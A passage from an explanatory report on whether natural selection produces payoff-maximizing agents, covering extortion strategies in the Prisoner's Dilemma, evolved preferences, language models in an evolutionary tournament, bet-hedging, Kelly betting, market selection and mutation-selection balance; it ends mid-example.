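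$$-\tfrac{2}{13}\,v_{CC} - \tfrac12\,v_{CD} + \tfrac{7}{26}\,v_{DC} = 0$$

Multiplying by 26 gives coefficients of −4, −13, 7 and 0. These are the values of $(s_X - 1) - 3(s_Y - 1)$ in the four outcomes. For example, mutual cooperation gives 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. The expression's long-run average is therefore zero, whatever Y does.

Y can raise its own score only by raising X's three times as much. Y does best by always cooperating. X then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so X averages 41/11 (about 3.73) and Y averages 21/11 (about 1.91). If Y always defects instead, both average 1.

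Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that improves its own score by small gradient steps. With an extortion factor of 5, they tried ten ways of weighting the steps. Every time, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and earning 1.59, while the extortioner earned 3.94. They had no proof that this always happens. Raising the factor brings the extortioner diminishing returns, because its best score cannot exceed 13/3. It also pushes the opponent's best score toward 1, which leaves the opponent little reason to cooperate.

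Press and Dyson call such an opponent an "evolutionary player". In this report's terms, it is a local optimizer with a fixed objective, because X's strategy never changes. They acknowledge that Darwinian evolution in a population does not strictly fit their sense of "evolutionary", so their title is easy to misread as a claim about which strategies win under natural selection.

An ideal maximizer would also give in if it knew that X's strategy was fixed. Refusing hurts the opponent now, so it has a reason to refuse only if it expects X to react by offering a better deal later. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments that fit their analysis, in which people played against computer programs. When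 the games were long and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### Extortion in a population

A successful extortioner soon meets other extortioners. Each one's payoff must then exceed 1 by three times as much as the other's does, which is possible only if both get exactly 1.

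Here are the average scores for the extortioner with factor 3 and for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift:

| | Against Extortioner | Against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 1.45 | 3.00 |

The extortioner beats Win-Stay, Lose-Shift by 2.36 to 1.45 whenever they meet. But fitness depends on a strategy's payoffs across all its opponents, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift earns more against each type of opponent than the extortioner does against that same type. It therefore has the higher fitness at every population share, and extortion dies out under the replicator equation.

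*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) reached the same conclusion for a related strategy. Extortion is one type of zero-determinant strategy, a class that forces a linear relation between the two players' scores. The strategy in the paper's example, also from this class, fixes the opponent's score at 2. It beats Win-Stay, Lose-Shift by about 2.45 to 2 in direct play, but Win-Stay, Lose-Shift earns 3 against itself and drives the zero-determinant strategy extinct from every starting mix tested. Simulations with 1,024 agents, averaged over 40 runs, produced the same outcome.

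With mutation, a population that started with the zero-determinant strategy evolved into a generous cooperator, which cooperates 42% of the time even after mutual defection. Without mutation, the zero-determinant strategy would have narrowly beaten this cooperator, because it earns 2.125 against the cooperator, while the cooperator earns 2.11 against its own kind. But mutants of a zero-determinant strategy are usually not zero-determinant, and the strategy does poorly against many of them.

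Players who recognize their own kind can avoid the problem. Adami and Hintze gave the zero-determinant strategy a tag so that it could cooperate with other players carrying the tag and play as usual against everyone else. The tagged strategy beat Always Defect if it started with more than 20% of the population. They expect such an advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to imitate the tag or to recognize their own kind too.

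#### From extortion to generosity

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous zero-determinant strategies, the opposite of extortionate ones. A generous player cooperates fully with a fellow cooperator. If a match falls short of full mutual cooperation, the generous player accepts the larger part of the loss.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 point and its partner gains 3, so each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A generous player here ensures that its opponent's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is always 60% of its own. Against an extortioner with factor 3, the generous player earns 1/3 and the extortioner earns 1. But two generous players earn 2 each and two extortioners earn 0 each, so the generous strategy earns more than extortion against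 either opponent.

Generosity has limits. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no mutant replaces it more often than pure chance would allow. In a population of N individuals under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if the opponent's loss is at least

$$\frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

times the generous player's own loss. This fraction is 0.58 for N = 10 and approaches one half in large populations. A player who lets opponents off more lightly than that is open to replacement. The opponent's loss must also be smaller than the player's own, so no generous strategy of this kind is robust when N = 2.

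In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations of 100 players, populations that began with extortion moved to generosity. When they allowed all strategies with a one-round memory, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Hilbe and colleagues found that strategies resembling Win-Stay, Lose-Shift came to dominate large populations. Stewart and Plotkin also found that selection strongly favours strategies near Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, though they identified a strategy that can replace it. In both cases, the population abandons extortion and ends up largely cooperative.

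#### When extortion persists

In a population of two, an extortioner competes only with its victim, so it only has to outscore that victim. In a population of ten with one extortioner, the other nine also meet each other and earn 3 in those matches. With the scores in the table, the nine average 2.83 and the extortioner gets 2.36. Hilbe and colleagues show that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift always earns more than an extortioner once the population exceeds 1 + χ, where χ is the extortion factor. For a factor of 3, that threshold is four individuals. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, selection stopped favouring extortion above a population size of about ten.

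Extortion can still help cooperation get started. In a population of defectors, extortioners earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they have replaced enough defectors, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can spread and displace the extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues therefore call extortioners catalysts of cooperation.

Extortion can fare better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living in it, because extorting hosts never play against each other. If the microbes evolve faster than the hosts, they adapt to whatever the hosts do, and the hosts can evolve extortion strategies that make cooperation the microbes' best reply. In one simulation, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts gain because they are slow to improve their own strategy, which comes close to the contest Press and Dyson described,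 in which one side learns while the other holds still.

These results distinguish three predictions about a strategy: that it will win its matches, that it will do well in a population, and that it is the best reply to a particular opponent. Extortion wins its matches but disappears from large populations, and the best reply to an extortionist is unconditional cooperation.

### Which goals does selection favour?

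So far the inherited trait has been a strategy. But people who argue from evolution to optimizers often mean that selection produces agents that try to maximize something, and they usually assume this is the agent's own payoff.

*Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) tested this assumption in a model of a population divided into patches. Individuals interact within their patch, and these interactions can be complex and have many moves. The material payoffs they earn determine how well they survive and reproduce. Because neighbours may share ancestors, an individual may meet others of its own type more often than if it met members of the whole population at random.

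The paper examines which behaviour is uninvadable, meaning that no rare mutant type can spread against it. The criterion is invasion fitness, which measures how well a mutant lineage multiplies over many generations while still rare. The paper then examines whether individuals in an uninvadable population behave as if each were maximizing its own goal.

No simple goal for individuals works in every case, because invasion fitness is a property of a lineage of genes over several generations. A mutant's behaviour can alter how many relatives live around its descendants, which changes how much effects on neighbours should count. A goal function with fixed weights for the population's structure does not account for this change.

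If selection is weak, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, the answer becomes yes. The pattern of relatedness is then nearly the same as it would be without selection, so fixed weights are enough. At an uninvadable state, individuals behave as if they were playing a Nash equilibrium with a goal made up of their own payoff, the payoff the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and the difference between their payoff and that of their neighbours. Alger, Lehmann and Weibull (2015), in the working-paper version, call these parts selfishness, Kantian morality and local rivalry. The second is named after Immanuel Kant's principle of acting as one could want everyone to act.

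For two players who each choose a single action, a goal with these parts can take the form

$$U(a, b) = \alpha\,\pi(a|b) + \beta\,\pi(a|a) + \gamma\,[\pi(a|b) - \pi(b|a)]$$

where a is one's own action, b is the partner's, and α, β and γ are weights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing cooperation over defection changes U by 2β − 2α − 5γ against a cooperator and by 2β − α − 5γ against a defector.

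With no rivalry, and with weights α = 1 − r and β = r, the average gain from cooperating in a population with a share c of cooperators is

$$2r - (1 - r)(1 + c)$$

This is the same expression that gave cooperators their advantage under assortment. An agent that gives weight r to the question "what if everyone did this?" would therefore choose what selection favours when a fraction r of meetings are between partners of the same type. With r = 0.6, it cooperates with anyone. Adding a rivalry weight of 0.2 lowers each gain by 1, and the agent then defects against everyone. Rivalry matters when neighbours compete for the same places or resources, because harming a neighbour then leaves more for one's own offspring.

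Grafen's claim that organisms behave as if they were maximizing therefore needs a qualification here. Under weak selection, one can describe individuals as maximizers, but what they appear to maximize depends on the population they evolved in and on what their neighbours do, so it is not a fixed objective.

### Goals that change how others play

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, in *What to Maximize If You Must*, found another reason why selection may not favour agents who maximize their own payoff. If opponents can tell what an agent wants, they adjust their play to it, so an agent can get a higher real payoff by pursuing a goal that differs from that payoff. The paper proves that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of the distortion benefits the player.

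In a simple model, two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to produce. If they produce x and y units, the price is 1 − x − y and the first firm's profit is x(1 − x − y). When each firm maximizes its own profit, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

Now suppose the first firm values sales for their own sake, at 0.25 per unit on top of its profit. If its rival knows this, the rival expects it to produce more and cuts its own production to 1/4. The first firm produces 1/2 and earns a real profit of 0.125, while its profit-maximizing rival earns 0.0625. The size of the distortion matters, because a firm that valued sales at 1 per unit would produce so much that the price fell to zero.

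If the rival can't observe the distorted goal and keeps producing 1/3, the first firm produces about 0.458 and earns only 0.095. It would have earned more as a profit maximizer, because the distorted goal's whole advantage came from the rival's reaction.

In a population where firms can see each other's goals, selection on real profits settles on firms that maximize profit plus a bonus of 0.2 per unit. Profit maximizers can't invade this population, because a profit maximizer earns 0.071 against such a firm, while two such firms earn 0.08 each when they meet. But the population is poorer than it would be if all firms maximized profit, since each would then earn 0.111.

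Heifetz and his co-authors conclude that a population will not converge to payoff maximization under any process in which agents with higher real payoffs multiply faster. They add that payoff maximization need not prevail even when agents observe each other's preferences imperfectly.

The two lines of research make different assumptions about what others can observe. In the model of Lehmann and colleagues, the goal describes behaviour that persists, so nobody has to detect it. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) later gave individuals actual preferences, which it assumed were private. Population structure distorts the goals in that case, whereas for Heifetz and his co-authors the distortion comes from a goal's influence on opponents who know something about it. Predicting what selection among AI agents would favour therefore requires knowing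 whether the agents can inspect each other's goals or infer them from past behaviour.

### Learners who can change partners

Reinforcement learners can also come to cooperate because of how they are paired. In the model Russell and colleagues analysed, partners stay together only if both cooperate, so an agent whose only goal is its total reward can have a reason to cooperate.

Russell and colleagues compare this rule with three others. If partners always stay together or always separate, the population converges to pure defection, because these learners ignore their partner's earlier moves when choosing their own. A rule that keeps two defectors together and separates all other pairs works as well over two rounds as the rule that keeps cooperators together. When only defectors stay together, an agent that defects risks being stuck with another defector, while an agent that cooperates always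 gets a new partner.

Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is b Var − 2c, where c is again the cost of cooperating. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the mechanism can work only if b exceeds 8c. (The paper states only b > 4c, which is necessary but weaker than its formula implies.) Longer episodes relax this requirement because good partners are then worth more.

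Their simulations trained 1,000 agents for five million episodes and were repeated 30 times, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. Under both selective rules, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. The starting distribution had a variance of 0.05, so the initial advantage of cooperating was 3 × 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.05, and the first updates pushed agents towards defection on average. Random differences in agents' experiences can raise the variance, which also explains how cooperation can appear when all agents start with the same policy. In further runs from identical policies, a higher learning rate made the agents diverge faster and allowed a cooperative cluster to form.

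An engineer could therefore change a population's long-run behaviour by changing the learning rate, without changing any agent's reward function. No one could have predicted from the reward function alone whether these learners would cooperate.

### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into a modern version of Axelrod's tournament. Most of their runs started with a population of 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. Every agent played every other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models received the payoffs, the history of the match, the probability that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximize their total score.

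After each of five phases, strategies multiplied according to the square of their average score per move relative to the mean. The models themselves did not change, so this was selection among ready-made policies and not training. In the runs with the more capable models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the results were:

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI model's cooperation rate | Gemini copies, first to last phase | OpenAI copies, first to last phase |
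|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |

When matches were likely to last, cooperating was advantageous and both models survived. When three quarters of matches ended after the first round, Gemini defected almost every time and took over most of the population. The only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that begins by defecting. The chance of another round was only 25%, well below the 50% that Tit for Tat needs to resist Always Defect, so theory predicts that cooperation would collapse. Two defectors earn only 1 point each, so the winners ended up in a low-scoring population.

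The OpenAI model had the same instruction to maximize its score, yet it cooperated more in the nearly one-shot game than in the longer ones. Neither the label "optimizer" nor the instruction to optimize was enough to predict what the trained system would do.

In the run with a 10% chance of ending, the most successful strategy was a program that Payne and Alloui-Cros call Bayesian, which grew from two copies to seven. It estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response to the most likely one. Bayesian is much closer to an ideal maximizer than Tit for Tat, and it did well by cooperating with only some opponents.

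In a final tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two models, the Bayesian program and a random player, starting with four copies of each. All three language models cooperated on more than 92% of moves. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and the OpenAI model with three, while the random player died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret Gemini's higher cooperation rate here as a sign that it recognized that its opponents were more sophisticated. A simpler explanation is that most of Gemini's opponents were now very cooperative.

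Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and all of these models are now old. Rounding also hid small differences. A strategy with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12% above the mean, and lost one only if it scored about 13% below. In the run with a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost copies in any phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a balance between different styles of play, but the differences in score may just have been too small to produce a whole extra copy.

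## Growth across generations against expected payoff

Selection can favor a different behavior from the one that maximizes expected payoff, even when no individual's payoff depends on others. This can happen when payoffs vary from one generation to the next, because a lineage's growth factors multiply over time, while expected payoff averages the possible outcomes of a single round.

Suppose each generation is equally likely to have a good year or a bad year. One type doubles its numbers in a good year and falls to 40% of them in a bad one, while a second type grows by 5% every year. The first type's average growth factor is 1.2, so a maximizer of expected offspring would prefer it to the second type, whose factor is 1.05. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the first type's numbers by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or about 0.894 per generation, so it shrinks over time.

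If each type starts with a million members and 50 of the next 100 years are good, the population ends with about 14 gamblers and about 130 million of the safe type. The expected number of gamblers is nevertheless about 83 trillion, because a few very unlikely runs of good years would produce enormous numbers of them. The gamblers come out ahead only if at least 60 of the 100 years are good, which has a probability of 2.8%. After 1,000 generations, their chance of being ahead is below one in a billion. The maximizer still chooses the gamble at every horizon, because the gamble always has the higher expected number of descendants.

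Let $r_t$ be a type's growth factor in generation t and $n_t$ its numbers. If the years are independent of each other, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{n_T}{n_0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln r_t \;\to\; E[\ln r]$$

A type's long-run growth factor, $e^{E[\ln r]}$, is its geometric mean fitness. The type with the highest geometric mean almost certainly takes over eventually, even if another type has a higher arithmetic mean.

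Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, calculate how much a gamble must offer to match the long-run growth of a safe option that yields c offspring. If the gamble has an even chance of yielding d fewer, it must otherwise yield $d + d^2/(c-d)$ more. For example, if the safe option yields 3 and the gamble's worse outcome is 2, its better outcome must be 4.5, because growth multiplies across generations and 2 × 4.5 = 3 × 3. The required gain grows without limit as the worse outcome approaches zero.

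### Shared and independent risk

In the example, a good year is good for every gambler at once. If each gambler instead has its own luck, then in any year about half of them leave 2 offspring and the rest leave 0.4 on average. In a large population, the good and bad luck average out within each generation, so the number of gamblers grows by a factor of very nearly 1.2 every year. Each individual faces the same odds as before, but the gamblers now displace the safe type instead of losing to it.

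Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, based a theory of how attitudes to risk evolve on this difference. In a constant environment, selection favours the type with the highest expected number of offspring, but in a varying one it favours types that are more averse to risk shared by the whole population than to risk each individual faces independently.

Most real risks are partly shared. A hard winter threatens every animal in a valley, but which of them a predator catches is mostly individual luck. Robson and the biologist John McNamara handled such cases by averaging in two stages. Let p(s) be the probability of environmental state s, and r(s) the type's mean number of offspring in that state, averaged over individual luck. Selection then favours the type with the highest

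$$\sum_s p(s)\,\ln r(s)$$

The average is arithmetic within a generation and geometric across generations, as in the "lineage exponent" Harris uses for self-designing AIs.

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives two approximations by the geneticist John Gillespie that show how much population size matters. When risk is entirely shared, fitness is roughly the mean number of offspring minus half the variance. When risk is entirely independent, the amount subtracted is the variance divided by the population size, N. The gamble has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.64, so the first formula gives 0.88, close to the exact 0.894. The second gives 1.2 − 0.64/N, which is below the safe type's 1.05 only in a population of four or fewer.

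Robson's example, which Okasha discusses, shows how far selection can depart from individual choice. Under option A, one coin toss decides whether everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. Under option B, each individual tosses its own coin and leaves 8.5 or 1. Anyone who cares only about their own offspring should choose A, because it offers the same odds and a higher maximum. But a lineage that always chooses A grows by a factor of √9 = 3 per generation, while one that always chooses B grows by a factor of 4.75. This is compatible with the earlier result that the replicator equation eliminates strictly dominated strategies, because the dominated strategy there earned less in every state of the population, whereas B's lineage does better than A's whenever A's toss yields 1.

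Not every shared risk carries this penalty. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* treats the problem in continuous time and separates two kinds of shared risk. If the environment makes birth and death rates fluctuate, the logarithm of population size grows at the average of the rates, and ordinary expected utility can represent the evolved attitude to that risk. Natural disasters, which cut the population all at once, need a separate term. To assess a shared risk, one therefore has to know whether its payoffs are rates or whole growth factors.

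### Lineages that toss coins

When no single action is safe in every year, a lineage can do best if its members behave differently. Suppose one action yields 3 offspring in a sunny year and none in a rainy one, and the other does the reverse. The weather is the same for everyone, and the chance of sun is 0.75. The first action yields 2.25 offspring on average and the second yields 0.75, so an individual maximizing its expected offspring always chooses the first.

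A lineage that always does so dies out in the first rainy year. If instead each member chooses the first action with probability f, a large lineage grows by 3f in sun and 3(1 − f) in rain, and the logarithm of its long-run growth factor is

$$\ln 3 + 0.75\ln f + 0.25\ln(1-f)$$

The slope is zero where 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.75.

| Chance of choosing the first action | Average offspring | Long-run growth factor |
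|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| 0.90 | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0 |

The average payoff keeps rising down the table while growth falls sharply. A lineage that prepares for rain only 1% of the time still survives each rainy year but shrinks in the long run.

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it gives up some average success for steadier growth. Cooper and Kaplan described the random version in 1982 as adaptive coin-flipping. The randomness has to occur within a lineage. If 75% of the population always chose the first action and 25% always chose the second, the first rainy year would eliminate the first type. Mixing can also help when no outcome is fatal. In the opening example, a lineage whose members gamble about a quarter of the time and otherwise play safe grows by a factor of 1.069 per generation, faster than either pure type.

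The best mix matches the weather (75 to 25) only if the wrong action yields no offspring. If it yields half an offspring on average, the best mix is 85 to 15, and if it yields one, the first action is best every time. Brennan and Lo offer this theory as an explanation for probability matching, which experimenters have observed in people, pigeons, fish and bees. Asked to guess the tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, people tend to guess heads about 60% of the time, though always guessing heads would win more often. A wrong guess in a laboratory does little harm, so the explanation is plausible only if the habit evolved where mistakes were close to fatal for everyone who made them. Brennan and Lo predict that matching should fail when the stakes are different, and experiments have found departures from it.

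If each individual's weather is independent, selection no longer favours mixing. Brennan and Lo prove that the best behaviour for the individual is then also the best for the lineage. Here, that behaviour is always choosing the first action, and the population grows by a factor of 2.25 per generation. After 50 generations, it would be about 920,000 times as large as the best mixed lineage under shared weather.

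A policy-gradient learner with a reward of 3 or 0 would move towards the first action in both cases. Its expected update depends only on average reward, so training on batches of episodes that share the same weather makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction. The result would differ if an engineer kept a large population of policies, ran each one many times per round with the same weather for every run in that round, and copied each in proportion to its total reward. Because those totals would multiply from round to round, the policy with the 75 to 25 mix would take over.

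### Would selection make agents irrational?

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility. Okasha asks whether selection would produce such agents. A utility equal to the agent's number of offspring would work if all risk were independent, as would the logarithm of that number if all risk were shared. Okasha objects to some writers' use of the second result as an evolutionary foundation for logarithmic utility, because it covers only the special case in which all risk is shared.

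In general, no utility function of an agent's own offspring predicts what selection favors. In Robson's example, any agent that prefers more offspring to fewer would pick A, but selection favors the other option. Selection depends on which part of the risk an individual shares with others, and that can't be determined from the individual's odds alone.

McNamara described the winning type in another way. It maximizes average offspring, with each state's probability divided by the population's mean offspring in that state and then rescaled. In the weather example, a population with the best mix averages 2.25 offspring in sun and 0.75 in rain. The weights are 0.75/2.25 and 0.25/0.75, which are equal, so the population behaves as if sun and rain were equally likely. Okasha sees a close resemblance to theories in which decision weights differ from probabilities, an idea that goes back to the economist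 Maurice Allais. He also cites experiments in which rats violated the axioms of expected utility in similar ways to people. Those experiments are weaker evidence because they don't show that shared risk in the rats' past caused the violations.

Expected utility can be restored if an agent cares about its offspring relative to the population's average in the same year, an approach Okasha credits to the economist Philip Curry and to Grafen. In the mixed population, the first action then has an expected value of 0.75 × 3/2.25 = 1, and the second has 0.25 × 3/0.75 = 1. The members who prepare for rain have fewer offspring on average, but in a rainy year each of them contributes more to the next generation. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen uses this to answer the suggestion that adaptive coin-flipping is a form of altruism, in which some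 individuals do worse for the good of the lineage, because no one is worse off in expected relative success.

He also thinks the term "bet-hedging" misleads people into believing that an individual benefits from less variation in its own number of offspring. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a mother can produce offspring suited to one or the other. One type of mother always produces one of each, so she has one survivor every year. Another tosses a coin and produces two of the same kind, so she has two survivors or none. In a large population, both types average one survivor per mother in every year, and selection favors neither because only variation in the lineage's total matters.

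Grafen states that the rescue requires random mixtures of any two possible behaviours to be possible too. Without mixtures, it can fail. In Robson's example, an individual choosing A in a population that always chooses B has an expected relative success of 5/4.75, or about 1.05. It appears to do better than its neighbours, but its lineage would lose out to theirs. If mixing is possible, the best lineage chooses A about 7% of the time and B otherwise, and both options then have a relative value of exactly 1.

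Relative success is also not a fixed objective, because how much of it an action brings depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Okasha doubts that organisms could track it. He considers it quite plausible that evolution instead produced creatures that care about food, sex and their own offspring, and therefore sometimes violate expected utility theory.

### Survival in markets

An investor who reinvests all her wealth is in the same position as a lineage. Cooper (2013) draws this parallel in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*. Economists had long made their own selection arguments. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by realizing positive profits, whatever reasoning produced them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with his statement that the mark of success is realized profit,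 not maximum profit. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that because competition removes firms that don't maximize returns, economists may treat the survivors as if they did. This market selection hypothesis goes beyond Alchian's claim, since a firm can survive without maximizing profit, as Demski also points out.

Tjalling Koopmans objected that anyone who uses selection to justify assuming profit maximization should model the selection itself. Blume and Easley (2002) took up his suggestion in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*. In their model, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, and selection favours the profit maximizers. Yet the market's long-run behaviour differs from what one would predict by assuming from the start that every firm maximizes profit.

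The Kelly rule, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, is the investor's counterpart of geometric mean fitness. An investor who follows it bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on tomorrow's weather at 0.50 each and pays 1 for each correct ticket. The chance of sun is again 0.75, and four investors bet all their wealth every day, divided between sun and rain.

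| Investor's aim | Belief about sun | Share staked on sun | Average growth factor | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 75% | 100% | 1.50 | 0 |
| Expected square root of wealth | 75% | 90% | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Expected logarithm of wealth | 80% | 80% | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| Expected logarithm of wealth (Kelly) | 75% | 75% | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The third investor is wrong about the weather but still grows faster than the second, who is right. In this example, survival depends at least as much on attitude to risk as on accuracy.

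In 1992 Blume and Easley studied markets in which the traders' own demand sets the prices. If all traders reinvest the same fraction of their wealth, and trader i spends a share $\alpha_i(s)$ of it on assets that pay in state s, then after state s occurs her share of total wealth, $w_i$, becomes

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,\alpha_i(s)}{\sum_j w_j\,\alpha_j(s)}$$

This has the same form as the replicator rule with separate generations and Bayes' rule. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022) extend this equivalence in *Bayes and Darwin* and suggest that the mix of types in a population can encode the regularities of a random environment. In the market, no trader outgrows one whose spending matches the true probabilities. A trader with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk may spend differently, and can grow more slowly than a trader with false beliefs whose spending happens to be closer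 to those probabilities.

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, reached a different conclusion for traders who also choose how much to save. In complete markets, where people can trade every risk, attitude to risk drops out. Efficient trade between traders i and j requires that at date t

$$\frac{u_i'(c_i)}{u_j'(c_j)} = k\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\beta_i}\right)^{t}\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i}$$

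Here $u'(c)$ is the extra utility from a little more consumption, β is the trader's discount factor (higher for more patient people), π is the probability the trader gave in advance to the events that have occurred, and k is a constant. If the economy's total consumption stays within positive bounds and extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, trader i vanishes when the right-hand side goes to infinity. The right-hand side contains only patience and beliefs, so two traders with accurate beliefs and equal patience both survive, even if one's utility is the square root of consumption and the other's is its logarithm.

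A more patient trader can outlast one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose the weather is independent from day to day. Let β be a trader's discount factor, and let D be the average daily shortfall in the log-probability the trader gives to what happens, compared with someone who knows the true odds. The trader with the higher ln β − D survives. Believing in an 80% chance of sun when the truth is 75% gives a D of 0.0074. A trader with that belief and a discount factor of 0.96 scores −0.048, while an accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 scores −0.051, so the accurate trader vanishes. When discount factors are equal, markets favour traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial hypotheses include the truth. Among these traders, Blume and Easley find that selection depends on how many parameters each has to learn.

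The 1992 and 2006 results differ because the 1992 model held saving rates equal and the 2006 model let traders choose them. The 2006 result also requires complete markets. Blume and Easley show that if people cannot insure against some risks, utility functions can again affect survival and the market selection hypothesis fails. They later added that the survival conditions in all these papers are necessary but not sufficient.

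### A maximizer of log growth

An ideal maximizer of the expected logarithm of a lineage's growth would choose whatever selection favours, so selection and optimization don't really disagree here. It would choose the safe option in the opening example, mix 75 to 25 when the weather is shared, and stake 75% on sun. Its objective is also fixed for a given environment.

But this objective restates the selection criterion. Specifying it requires already knowing that growth factors multiply and which risks members of the lineage share. An agent that maximizes the logarithm of its own offspring gets Robson's example wrong. It would also refuse the opening gamble when luck is independent, even though taking the gamble then leads to faster growth. More elaborate objectives can work. Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2015) describe expected-utility agents who rank lists containing one outcome for each person,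 and can therefore be sensitive to shared risk. However, someone still has to choose that objective over the many others that are equally consistent.

The economist Paul Samuelson raised a similar objection to the Kelly rule, arguing that it is optimal only for investors whose utility is logarithmic. Over a long enough period, a Kelly investor is almost certain to end up richer than one who follows a different fixed rule. The investor in the table who cares about the square root of wealth still does better by her own objective if she stakes 90% on sun, because the rare outcomes in which she ends up far richer matter more to her than the likely shortfall. An engineer who rewards a trading program for its average wealth at the end of each episode has chosen a third objective, and the best policy for it is to stake everything on sun.

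## Mutation, drift and the preference for broad peaks

The growth of a lineage also depends on how accurately its members reproduce. If parents often have mutant offspring, the fitness of those mutants affects how fast the lineage grows.

Suppose type H has fitness 2, but only 40% of its offspring are of type H and the other 60% are sterile mutants. Types J and K have fitness 1. Half of J's offspring are J, 40% are K and 10% are sterile, and K's offspring follow the same pattern with J and K swapped. In each generation, H multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. J's exact copies would multiply by only 0.5 on their own, but J and K keep producing each other, so together they multiply by 0.9. If H starts with 99% of the population, J and K overtake it in the 40th generation and eventually replace it. An ideal maximizer of fitness would choose H. (Both growth factors are below one, but the shares depend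 only on their ratio.)

### Selection with copying errors

The chemist Manfred Eigen published the general model in 1971. Let $f_m$ be the fitness of type m, and $Q_{nm}$ the probability that an offspring of type m is of type n. If $y_m$ is the number of individuals of type m, the next generation has

$$y_n' = \sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m$$

Each generation multiplies the counts of each type by the same matrix, which is mutation times fitness. In the long run, the shares approach the leading eigenvector of that matrix, the mix of types that it enlarges most without changing the proportions. The eigenvalue is the growth factor, which is 0.9 in the example. The eigenvector has 45% J, 45% K, 10% sterile newborns and no H. Mean fitness drops from 1.99 to 0.80 in one generation, because H has so many sterile offspring, and then climbs to 0.9.

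Harris notes that if mutation from n to m is as likely as from m to n, all the eigenvalues are real and the shares settle without cycling. If, in addition, each type's exact copies are at least as common as its fertile mutants, the population steadily increases

$$R = \frac{\sum_{n,m} f_n y_n\,Q_{nm}\,f_m y_m}{\sum_n f_n\,y_n^2}$$

which rises from 0.80 to 0.90 in the example. R is a potential in the earlier sense, a fixed function that selection climbs although mean fitness falls.

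### A tall narrow peak and a low broad one

Harris gives a formula for a continuous landscape. Fitness falls off from a peak of height $f_{max}$ as a bell curve of width s in each of d dimensions, and every offspring differs from its parent by a random step with standard deviation σ in each dimension. Selection pulls the population in towards the peak, and mutation spreads it out again. If V is the population's variance in each dimension, the two balance when

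$$V = \frac{V s^2}{V + s^2} + \sigma^2$$

where the fraction is the variance left after selection. Solving for V and averaging fitness over the population gives the growth factor

$$\lambda = f_{max}\left(\frac{2}{2 + \nu + \sqrt{\nu^2 + 4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

Take two dimensions and two peaks far apart, one with height 2 and width 1, the other with height 1 and width 10:

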